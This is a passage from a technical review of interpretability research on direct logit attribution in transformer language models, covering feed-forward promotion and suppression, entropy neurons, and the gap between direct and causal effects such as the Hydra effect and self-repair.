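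By the middle of the network, attention has moved information from other words into each position, so a position's vector no longer represents only the word that stands there. Ferrando and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each vector came from each input word and divided the position's DLA among the words accordingly. Suppose two positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit, and a word makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second. The word receives 5 + 1 = 6. On tests where the words that determine the right grammatical form are known, the corrected and uncorrected versions usually identified them about equally well. The correction helped most when these words were far from the prediction, especially for subject-verb agreement. The correction simplifies by assuming that information mixes in fixed proportions.

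A head in the larger Pythia-6.9b shows how much the uncorrected split can mislead. It attends to the words "plays the sport of" but favours basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier heads had copied facts about the player to those words. When they blocked attention from these words back to the name, the head raised the logits of the same set of sports for every player. Its DLA by source position attributes the answer to the words about sport, although the deciding information came from the name. They consider the split mostly sensible for short prompts and potentially misleading for long ones. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* adds up such terms over whole spans of the prompt to compare two sources of input, so the same caution applies.

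In all these cases, DLA credits the component that wrote to the final position, not the ones that supplied its input. Chen and colleagues try to trace the credit further back. They hold attention weights and neuron activations at their observed values and divide each component's DLA among the earlier components that produced its input. For an attention head, they trace credit through its queries, keys and values, which they weight equally by convention.

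One test of the procedure used the smallest GPT-2 and sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. Earlier intervention experiments had established three connections between types of attention heads for this task. For each connection, the expected type of head was among the sources of credit in at least 95% of traces. But components in the first layer also received high credit, even on control prompts in which no name was repeated and the task didn't arise. A large share of credit can therefore reflect something the model does on every prompt. Comparison with a control prompt reveals this, if a suitable one exists.

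### Attention and feed-forward layers in three decompositions

Factual recall is the best-studied case. Chughtai and colleagues analyzed 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as the country of a landmark or the sport of an athlete. They sorted attention heads by which part of the prompt their DLA comes from. Subject heads get more than ten times as much DLA from the subject ("The Colosseum") as from the relation ("is in the country of"), relation heads show the reverse, and mixed heads fall in between. The table gives the shares of the answer's final logit, measured relative to the vocabulary average, in Pythia-2.8b.

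| Source | Share of the answer's logit |
|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% |
| Relation heads | 24% |
| Mixed heads | 27% |
| Feed-forward layers | 30% |

Attention heads account for 69% of the contributions that raise the answer's logit, and feed-forward layers account for 30%. The calculation leaves out several components that lower the logit.

The 30% also depends on what the right answer is compared with. At the last token, the feed-forward layers raise the right answer no more than other answers that fit the relation. For the Colosseum, they raise "Italy" relative to the vocabulary as a whole but don't help the model choose it over "Spain". Their share of the logit difference between the right country and another country would be much smaller and could be negative.

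Yet the figure may understate how much feed-forward layers contribute overall. Earlier studies cited by Chughtai and colleagues found that feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens retrieve facts about the subject, which attention heads later copy to the last token. DLA at the last token attributes the effect of these facts to the heads rather than to the feed-forward layers that retrieved them.

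The average also hides differences between relations. In another experiment, the researchers removed only the direct path from a group of components to the logits, so later layers still received the original outputs. For sports, removing the feed-forward layers' direct path raised the model's loss by 483%, more than for any group of heads. For the country of a landmark, removing the relation heads' direct path had the largest effect, raising the loss by 710%, compared with 207% for the feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers had the largest effect for four of the eight relations tested. All three kinds of heads also appeared in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but most of the numerical evidence comes from Pythia-2.8b and a small, handwritten set of prompts.

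Feed-forward layers dominate in the case of forbidden words. When a prompt tells the model to avoid a word, attention in the last three layers pushes against it, and the feed-forward layers push toward it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports these contributions to the word's logit:

| | Feed-forward layers | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeys | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Model uses the word anyway | +12.4 | −0.8 |

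According to *Semantic Gravity Wells*, both parts contribute to the failures, and the feed-forward part differs more between the two groups, by 2.7 logits compared with 0.4. We give the individual values less weight because they divide the logit of a single token without comparing it with a rival's. Some of the +12.4 may therefore be an increase that the feed-forward layers give to many tokens at once. If that common increase differs between the two groups of prompts, it may also account for some of the 2.7 gap.

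A feed-forward layer can also dominate in transformers trained on tasks other than language. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small two-layer transformers, each with about 500,000 parameters, to sort elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory, into two classes. Because the models have only two possible outputs, the logit difference is the natural quantity to divide. In absolute value, the last feed-forward layer contributed on average 3.2 times as much as the first and 7.5 times as much as an individual attention head.

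The second ratio is less impressive than it sounds because each model has eight heads. If the average head contributes 1/7.5 as much as the last feed-forward layer, all eight together contribute about as much as the layer does. The heads' share of the variation in the logit difference, less than 15%, is more informative. Much of what they add must therefore be similar from curve to curve, or cancel out, and it does little to separate the classes.

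Konda found a related problem when splitting the last feed-forward layer into its 512 neurons. The neurons whose value vectors most affected the logit difference per unit of activation weren't always useful for separating the classes. Summing the DLA of only a few of them did no better than chance, while summing 20 scored 0.956 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A separately trained classifier scored 0.992 using the 20 neurons whose activations differed most between the classes. A neuron can have a large DLA on every input and still carry little information about which answer is right, so it helps to report how the terms vary across inputs as well as their average size.

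These three studies show that either attention or feed-forward layers can supply most of a final score. They don't establish a general ratio between the two contributions, because the tasks and models have little in common and the studies report different quantities. One reports shares of a centred logit, another raw logits, and the third a difference between two classes.

### Splitting the score into features

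Splitting by component shows where a score comes from but not which aspect of the token it supports. The token "bug" can mean an insect or a software error, and a single row of the unembedding serves both meanings. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, split the token direction instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding, so that each row becomes a combination of a limited number of shared feature directions $d_i$:

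$$u_t=\mu+\sum_i w_{t,i}\,d_i+e_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, $w_{t,i}$ is the weight of feature $i$ in token $t$, and $e_t$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For a normalized vector $\tilde h$, the logit difference between two tokens is then

$$\tilde h\cdot(u_a-u_b)=\sum_i (w_{a,i}-w_{b,i})\,(\tilde h\cdot d_i)+\tilde h\cdot(e_a-e_b).$$

The average row cancels, and every remaining term except the final residual belongs to one feature. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The features contribute 20.43 and the residual −0.06. The largest terms belong to features whose top tokens concern software defects.

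Since both splits are linear, one could combine them to calculate how much of a layer's term passes through the software features. This would distinguish a layer that supports "bug" as a software error from one that supports it as an insect, even if both have the same DLA for the token.

The sum is exact for any set of features because the residual absorbs whatever they miss, so the features should be judged by how small the residual is. Across 8,009 logit differences in six models, He and colleagues found that the features alone gave the right sign in 92.6% of cases, with a median error of 10.1%. Depending on the model, 72% to 81% of the differences had both the right sign and an error below half of the true difference, 9 to 17 percentage points more than with the best of six simpler methods. In Gemma-4-E2B, however, replacing the whole unembedding with its reconstruction preserved the top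 token in only 33% of cases.

The features separate meanings. For 20 ambiguous words, He and colleagues selected the eight features that best distinguished each meaning in training sentences and used them to classify new sentences. In Qwen3.5-2B, accuracy was 89.9% with each meaning weighted equally, compared with 40.8% when they shuffled the labels before selecting features. A classifier using the complete vector reached 95.8%, so a few features captured most of the available information about the meaning.

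Features can also reveal agreement between readouts whose top tokens differ. He and colleagues fitted one J-lens on English text and another on German text, both for Qwen3.5-9B. Given the same vectors, the two lenses produced different top tokens for up to 87% of prompts. At one layer, however, the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens for 81% of prompts. Comparing top tokens would have missed this overlap, because a word and its translation have separate rows in the unembedding.

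## How feed-forward updates change the running prediction

Direct logit attribution measures how much a feed-forward layer adds to a token's score, but not whether the addition changes the ranking. A contribution of 3 may leave the leading token in first place, while a contribution of 0.1 may replace it if two tokens are nearly level. Two studies of models from 2019 therefore followed the top-ranked token through each feed-forward addition. A single addition usually left the top token unchanged, and the most active neurons mostly raised the scores of candidate tokens rather than lowering them. In the last few layers, however, some neurons lower the scores of particular tokens, and others reduce the model's confidence while hardly affecting the ranking.

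### Four outcomes of one addition

In their 2020 study of the 16-layer Wikipedia model, Geva and colleagues compared three top-ranked tokens at every layer. They decoded the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer writes to it, the feed-forward output on its own, and the sum of the two. With A, B and C for different tokens, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Residual stream | Feed-forward output | Sum |
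|---|---|---|---|
| The residual stream's token survives | A | B | A |
| Both agree | A | A | A |
| The feed-forward token wins | A | B | B |
| A third token emerges | A | B | C |

If both vectors rank A first, their sum must also rank A first, because A has the highest score in each.

In the vast majority of examples, the residual stream's top token stayed the same after the feed-forward update, and in most of these the feed-forward output had a different top token. When the update did change the residual stream's top token, the replacement was usually a third token and rarely the feed-forward output's top token.

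As with the value vectors within one layer, addition can produce a top prediction that neither the residual stream nor the feed-forward layer ranked first. Suppose the residual stream gives tokens A, B and C scores of 6, 0 and 5, and the feed-forward layer adds 0, 3 and 2. The totals are 6, 3 and 7, so C has the highest score.

Geva and colleagues conjectured that the feed-forward layer may "veto" the leading token, shifting probability to other candidates near the top. But the four outcomes don't show whether the layer vetoed the leading token or promoted another one. If the layer in the example had added −2, 1 and 0, the totals would have been 4, 1 and 5. C's total would still have been 1 higher than A's, and the ratio of their probabilities would have been the same, but because the layer lowered A by 2 rather than raising C by 2.

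They also examined 100 last-layer changes that produced a third token. In 66 of them, the new word was distant in meaning from the old one, as when "people" became "same". In the other 34 it was related, as when "later" became "earlier" or "gastric" became "stomach". So even the last feed-forward layer does more than choose between similar words. This classification doesn't show whether the new word was a better prediction.

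### Scores of rising and falling candidates

In 2022, Geva and colleagues examined individual neurons to test whether feed-forward layers work by promotion or elimination. They ran the Wikipedia model and a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text that neither model had seen in training. In each layer, they selected the ten dominant sub-updates, which are the longest weighted value vectors $c_i v_i$. They calculated each one's score for a chosen token, $c_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)$, in two kinds of events.

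In a saturation event, a feed-forward layer moves the model's eventual prediction into first place, and it stays there through the last layer. In an elimination event, the layer pushes the current top token out of first place. For each example, the study used the elimination event with the largest drop in rank. A single update that moves "dog" from third place to first and "cow" from first to fifth may be both a saturation event for "dog" and an elimination event for "cow".

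| Average scores from the ten dominant sub-updates | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| Wikipedia model, saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| Wikipedia model, elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

The eliminated tokens have mean scores close to zero in both models, whereas their means should be clearly negative if the dominant neurons vetoed candidates. In GPT-2, the rising token gets a mean of 1.3 from each of ten neurons, or 13 in total, while the falling token gets about 1. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens, so a leading token loses its place because others overtake it.

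The evidence is clearer for GPT-2 than for the Wikipedia model, where the two means are almost equal and only the highest scores differ much. The study also used raw scores without subtracting the vocabulary average, so its results don't rule out relative suppression, in which a token's score rises by less than the average token's.

The ten dominant sub-updates typically account for about 5% of the combined length of all sub-updates in a layer. In GPT-2's saturation events, ten randomly chosen neurons gave the rising token a mean score of only 0.01 each. But over all 4,096 neurons in a layer, that average would add up to about 41, three times the total from the dominant ten. This estimate is rough because the average is rounded, but it shows that many weak neurons could together matter more than a few strong ones. The promotion finding is therefore well supported for the strongest neurons,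 but less so for whole layers.

### Why the last layers are an exception

Geva and colleagues also broke the scores down by layer for the token that ranked first before each feed-forward addition. The mean score was zero or above until the last few layers (23 and 24 in GPT-2, 14 to 16 in the Wikipedia model), where some dominant sub-updates gave that token strongly negative scores.

To find the source of extreme scores, such as those beyond ±10 in GPT-2, researchers grouped value vectors that point in similar directions and checked which groups produced them. A few groups, containing only 1.7% of GPT-2's value vectors, accounted for these scores. Some of these vectors are spread over all layers and promote common tokens, such as function words. Others are in the upper layers and promote tokens that are unlikely in almost any context, such as rare words.

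A vector that ranks rare tokens first can give a plausible candidate a very negative score, but if it lowers the scores of all plausible candidates by about the same amount, their order doesn't change. Geva and colleagues suggested that these neurons pass on a prediction that is already complete. The extreme groups were mostly active when the input had at most three tokens or when the next token was easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. On this account, the negative scores in the last layers mostly don't rule out one candidate in favour of another.

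Later work did find neurons that lower specific tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes prediction neurons, which raise a coherent set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged, and suppression neurons, which lower such a set. It also describes partition neurons, which raise one part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. Prediction and suppression neurons both have static scores with high kurtosis, but the skew is positive for prediction neurons, whose few extreme tokens score above the others, and negative for suppression neurons, whose extreme tokens score below.

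This gives suppression a meaning that doesn't depend on raw scores. Lowering the scores of ten tokens by 2 has exactly the same effect on the probabilities as raising every other token's score by 2. Either way, the same ten tokens stand out because they become less likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses these results to amend the 2022 conclusion, concluding that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress concepts.

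The classification uses only the weights, so it doesn't show how often or how strongly a neuron is active. In models with gated layers, it also doesn't determine the direction of a neuron's effect, because the coefficient can be negative. Gerstner and Schütze report that prediction and suppression neurons also tend to be in the last layers of OLMo-7B, a gated model.

### Two practical uses

If feed-forward neurons promote concepts, increasing a neuron's activation should make text about its concept more likely. Geva and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 1,225 prompts that tend to lead to very toxic text. They searched the value vectors' top tokens for words such as "safe" and "thank", picked ten vectors, and set their coefficients to 3, which is high for this model. An automatic classifier then judged 20-token continuations.

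| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors that a classifier rated non-toxic | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing, an earlier method | 37.2% | 23.9 |

The hand-picked vectors almost halved the share of toxic continuations but raised perplexity by 17%. The third row is a control, using vectors whose top tokens were harmless but that weren't chosen for any common theme. These reduced toxicity much less, so adding just any ten harmless vectors isn't enough to get the full effect.

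The experiment supports the link between a value vector's top tokens and its effect on the output. It doesn't show that the neurons normally prevent toxic text, since the researchers set the coefficients themselves, regardless of the prompt. Most of the ten vectors enter the residual stream several layers before the output, so later layers may have produced part of the effect.

In the second application, Geva and colleagues used the dominant sub-updates to detect when a prediction was final, so that the model could skip the remaining layers. They used the Wikipedia model because only 15% of its predictions required all layers, compared with 34% in GPT-2. For each layer, they recorded which groups of value vectors the ten dominant sub-updates belonged to when the prediction became final at that layer and when it became final later. On a new example, the model stopped at the first layer where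 the active groups were more similar to those recorded for predictions that became final there than to those recorded for predictions that became final later.

The early prediction matched the full model's in 94.1% of cases and saved an average of 20% of the layers, or 3.2 out of 16. Agreement doesn't mean the predicted word was correct, and the study counted savings only where the two predictions agreed. Classifiers trained on the residual stream did about as well, with 94.4% agreement and 18.8% of layers saved. The dominant neurons therefore carry a usable signal that the prediction is final, but the result doesn't show that they made it final.

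### Neurons that change confidence

A neuron can also change the probabilities without favouring any token, by making the final vector longer so that the normalization shrinks every logit. The distribution becomes flatter, but the order of the tokens stays the same. The usual measure of flatness is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_t p_t\log p_t,$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

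Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied how these entropy neurons work. They looked for neurons in the last feed-forward layer that have unusually long value vectors but raise or lower all tokens' logits by nearly the same amount, a shift that the softmax cancels. The long vectors are surprising at first, because weight decay penalizes large weights and these seem to do little.

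The explanation lies in the unembedding. In the smallest GPT-2, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Suppose a neuron's contribution $n$ lies there and is perpendicular to the rest of the final vector, $h$. With $r$ for the root mean square and $z$ for the logits without the neuron, the new logits are approximately

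$$z' \approx \frac{r(h)}{\sqrt{r(h)^2+r(n)^2}}\;z.$$

If $n$ is as long as $h$, every logit shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$. With only two tokens, a logit difference of 3 falls to 2.12, and the leading token's probability falls from 95% to 89%. DLA would give this neuron a term of almost zero.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism on 25,600 tokens of web text by replacing a neuron's activation with its average. They measured the change in the model's loss twice, first letting the normalization respond and then holding its scale at the original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all. They found similar neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

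Lower confidence helps when the model is about to make a confident mistake. One entropy neuron in the smallest GPT-2 slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses on wrong ones. In one example, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

The same neuron is active when text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues showed the model passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row. The model became much more confident in the second half because it could copy from the first. Limiting the neuron's activation to its first-half average reduced the entropy by up to another 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Its activation depended on the attention heads that detect repetition. When the researchers forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation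 fell close to its first-half level.

The study also describes token frequency neurons, which do change the ranking. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text, which moves the prediction toward or away from the overall token frequencies. On average, Pythia-410M gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies, so one of its token frequency neurons brings the prediction closer to these frequencies by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. The upper-layer vectors that promoted rare tokens in the 2022 study may do something similar, although no experiment has compared the two groups.

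Later work shows that entropy neurons are only part of how models control confidence. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), removing the three strongest entropy neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 to work without LayerNorm, which removes the scale that entropy neurons act on. The resulting models were overconfident, but disabling the entropy neurons didn't fully explain why. Removing the three neurons brought the compared models to the same entropy, yet their losses still differed by about 2%.

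Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from the base models they were trained from. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), the two kinds of models have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. The neurons could still differ in how strongly they activate.

### When late layers work against the right answer

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that the final layer often lowers the probability of correct answers, for example when a model names a country's capital. The paper proposes that the last feed-forward layer pulls the residual stream toward an average prediction for the training text. A prediction close to the average is rarely very wrong, so this would avoid the largest losses in training. Subtracting the constant part of the layer's estimated effect restored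 some of the correct answers in various models. The researchers could test the proposed explanation only on the GPT-2 family, because they lacked training data for the other models.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tests letter counting with prompts of the form "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer is 1, 2 or 3. Models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families did only about as well as random guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", and Llama spread its answers almost evenly. Yet simple classifiers could identify the correct count from the residual stream at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model went on to answer incorrectly.

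The researchers then took about 100 wrong answers from each of two models and used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the wrong answer and the correct one. The table shows how many percentage points each late component added to that gap.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last feed-forward layer | 4 | negligible |
| Last attention sublayer | 9 | 0.2 |
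| Last feed-forward layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The patterns were similar in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in instruction-tuned versions. The paper concludes that late components suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

The gap can widen without the last layer suppressing the right answer. Suppose the wrong answer's logit is 1 higher than the right one's, and the two tokens together have 10% of the probability. The wrong answer then has 7.3% and the right one 2.7%, a gap of 4.6 points. If the last layer raises both logits equally until the two tokens share all the probability, they have 73% and 27%. The gap has grown to 46 points, although the right answer is ten times as likely as before. This analysis also covered only wrong answers, so the gap had to be positive at the end.

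Activation patching provided some causal support, but the clearest sign of suppression came from a late attention head in Qwen, not from a feed-forward layer. A classifier may also find a count in a form that the model can't use. The classifiers were less accurate at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, than at the word. The experiments show that late layers favour a default answer, but not that they override a correct one.

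Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the late layers' contributions with DLA, which avoids the problem with probability gaps. They gave Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer base model, twelve example sentences, each with one of two arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The model then had to label a new sentence. The table breaks down the logit difference between the right label and the other one. The last column shows how this difference changes when the new sentence belongs to the other class.

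| | Original sentence | Change with the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last six layers | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Attention, the nine layers before | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Late feed-forward layers | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Total, including smaller terms | +0.68 | −1.33 |

The late feed-forward layers work against attention in both cases. Gao and Gao interpret these layers as a prior that favours the label the model has seen most often, but they may simply weaken whichever label attention favours. For the original sentence, they lower the right label by 0.11 relative to the other. When the class changes and attention favours the other label, their contribution becomes −0.11 + 0.25 = +0.14, so they lower the other label instead. A fixed preference for one label wouldn't change sign like this, and neither label is more frequent in these prompts, where each appears six times.

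Although their total is small and negative, the late feed-forward layers can also pass on the effects of attention heads. In another experiment, Gao and Gao took the outputs of twenty attention heads from a prompt in which an example sentence had been swapped for one of the other class. Inserting them into the original run changed the logit difference by −1.08. The change was −0.81 when the inputs to attention in the last six layers were held at their original values, and −0.39 when the feed-forward inputs were held as well. So the late feed-forward layers passed on about 40% of the heads' effect. In SmolLM3-3B they passed on 27%, but in Llama-3.2-3B, holding these inputs didn't reduce the effect at all.

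### Where promotion and suppression apply

Promotion better describes the strongest neurons before the last few layers, although the direct test used two ungated models from 2019. In the last layers, both descriptions apply, sometimes to different neurons in the same layer. Entropy neurons fit neither description because they shrink the logit differences between all tokens by the same proportion.

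Whether an update counts as suppression also depends on the comparison. With only two candidates, such as "foo" and "bar", raising one has the same effect on the comparison as lowering the other, so the in-context-learning result shows opposition to the right label but not suppression in any stronger sense. Showing that a layer suppresses an answer requires showing that the answer's logit falls relative to the rest of the vocabulary, or at least relative to several plausible alternatives. The letter-counting study didn't report this for individual feed-forward layers.

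Based on this evidence, we think late feed-forward layers tend to favour default answers and limit confidence, which can lower a correct answer or raise a wrong one. They do not always oppose what the prompt calls for or always lower the leading token. On the prompts that forbade a word, for example, they raised that word's logit.

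## Why a direct contribution differs from a causal effect

When a late feed-forward layer lowers the leading token's logit, it may be responding to the attention heads that raised it. If so, the layer would lower the logit less without those heads, and removing them would reduce the logit by less than they contributed. Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures what each component adds in a single run, so it can't show how later layers would behave if a component were removed. A component's direct contribution can therefore be large even if the model barely needs it, or zero even if it is essential. Ablation can reveal such cases, but it is also imperfect.

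### Direct, indirect and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference with three terms from causal analysis. Each is a change in a logit relative to a normal run. The total effect is the change when the experimenter replaces a component's output and every later layer responds. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter replaces the output but all other components keep their original outputs. The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its original output but later components take on the outputs they would have after the replacement.

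Because the final vector is a sum, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect as long as the final normalization scale stays fixed. Let $d_k$ be the DLA of component $k$ in the normal run and $d'_k$ its DLA in the altered run. Replacing the output of component $c$ then changes the logit by

$$\Delta z=\underbrace{d'_c-d_c}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k\text{ after }c}(d'_k-d_k)}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

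If the experimenter sets a component's output to zero, $d'_c=0$ and the direct effect is $-d_c$. So DLA is the direct effect of removing the component, with the sign reversed.

Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain", and a later layer cancels most of this by adding −1.8. Direct logit attribution (DLA) assigns the component a contribution of 2. Without the component, the later layer adds 0, so the difference falls by only 0.2. Removing the component therefore has a direct effect of −2, an indirect effect of +1.8, and a total effect of −0.2.

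In the opposite case, an early layer marks the subject as an Italian landmark, using a direction that has no direct effect on any logit. A later layer adds 3 to the logit difference whenever it detects the mark. The early layer's DLA is 0, but removing the layer lowers the logit difference by 3. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

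Components at earlier token positions can affect the final prediction only indirectly, because their outputs reach the last position only through attention. In the experiment with the labels "foo" and "bar", Gao and Gao identified about twenty middle-layer heads that copy the class of each example sentence to the label after it. These heads carried 64–92% of the effect of replacing a sentence with one from the other class, although their outputs at the label tokens have no direct effect on the final prediction.

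### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a contribution that later heads cancel almost completely. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a width of 512, trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. To track a component's output $b$ through the model, they used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

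If $a$ is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means the stream contains the full amount of $b$, and a ratio of 0 means none of it remains. If $a$ is another component's output, a ratio of −0.9 means the component removes 90% of $b$.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for one first-layer head's output stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell almost to 0 at the third layer's attention sublayer. Six of the eight heads in that sublayer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of about 91% of the first-layer head's output.

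The six heads could be writing the same vector whatever their input, so the opposite directions alone don't show that they respond to the first-layer head. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first-layer head's output from the vectors that the six heads use to compute their values, but left it in the residual stream. The median ratio after the third attention sublayer was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run. So most of the erasure depends on the first-layer head's output reaching the six heads' values.

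The researchers next measured how much this affects DLA. At every position in 30 texts, they calculated how much the first-layer head contributed to the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens. They did the same for the part of the six heads' output that depended on the first-layer head. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the six heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution.

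Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts on which DLA is misleading. They picked tokens whose unembedding directions align with the first-layer head's output, such as "bottom" and "Church", and wrote prompts that lead the model to predict them. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives "bottom" a higher logit than "top", and the first-layer head has high DLA for this difference. But the head's DLA stayed about the same when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text. The same change greatly altered the DLA of four other heads that also had high DLA on these prompts.

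The head therefore favours "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about, and later heads remove most of this preference. An analyst looking only at the cupboard prompt could wrongly conclude that the head uses information about where things are in a cupboard. Averaging over prompts with different right answers, which Janiak and colleagues recommend, would expose the mistake. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, and they chose the four prompts to produce this misleading result, so the study doesn't show how common it is.

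Layers in newer models also partly cancel each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the contributions of whole layers on about 100,000 tokens. In models from the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. If two such contributions are equally long, the later one removes a fifth of the earlier one. The pattern appeared during pretraining. When the researchers strengthened the earlier layer's contribution, the correction grew roughly in proportion.

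GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't have this pattern. Much of the early work with DLA used GPT-2, so that work may have understated how often neighbouring layers cancel each other. However, cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so we can't infer from these results how much of a particular token's DLA the next layer removes.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured direct and total effects in the Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of each attention or feed-forward layer with its output on other prompts, a method called resample ablation, and repeated this with 15 alternatives. For most prompts and layers, the damage to the prediction was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose information they might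 need.

To find out why, they compared the DLA of every later layer before and after the replacement. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the top token than before, and the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

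Late feed-forward layers compensated differently. In the normal run, they lowered the logit of the model's top token. When the researchers replaced the attention layer that had promoted this token, the feed-forward layers lowered its logit less.

Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, so removing a contribution of 2 would typically lower the logit by about 0.6. Attention accounted for more of the response after ablations in earlier layers. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from feed-forward layers, and a straight line fitted to the direct effects explained 92% of its variance.

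Erasure and backup can produce the same total effect. Suppose again that a component directly contributes 2 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. If the removal raises a later layer's DLA from −1.8 to 0, that layer had been erasing most of the contribution, so the component had little influence on the normal output. If the removal instead raises the later layer's DLA from 0 to 1.8, the component did supply the 2 in the normal run, and the later layer replaces most of it when the component is gone. Comparing the later layer's DLA in the two runs distinguishes these cases.

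Researchers had suspected that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggested that parts of a network may sometimes break during ordinary training, which would reward redundancy, but they called this conjecture.

### Self-repair of individual heads

The Chinchilla experiment removed whole layers and used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and measured the effect on up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

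Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, direct logit attribution (DLA) hardly predicted how much removing them hurt the model's predictions.

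Some of this happens without any response from later layers. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If $r$ and $r'$ are the scales before and after the removal, $z$ is the original logit and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then

$$\Delta z=\left(\frac{r}{r'}-1\right)z+\frac{r}{r'}\,\Delta d.$$

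Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the scale ratio $r/r'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In Pythia models, attention and feed-forward sublayers in the same layer work in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after this head. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation and in all cases when they set the head's output to zero.

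Rushing and Nanda found that, across several models, normalization made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is a share of the direct effect, although their summary presents it as a possible share of self-repair. They counted negative shares as 0% and shares above 100% as 100%, which can distort the average. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate.

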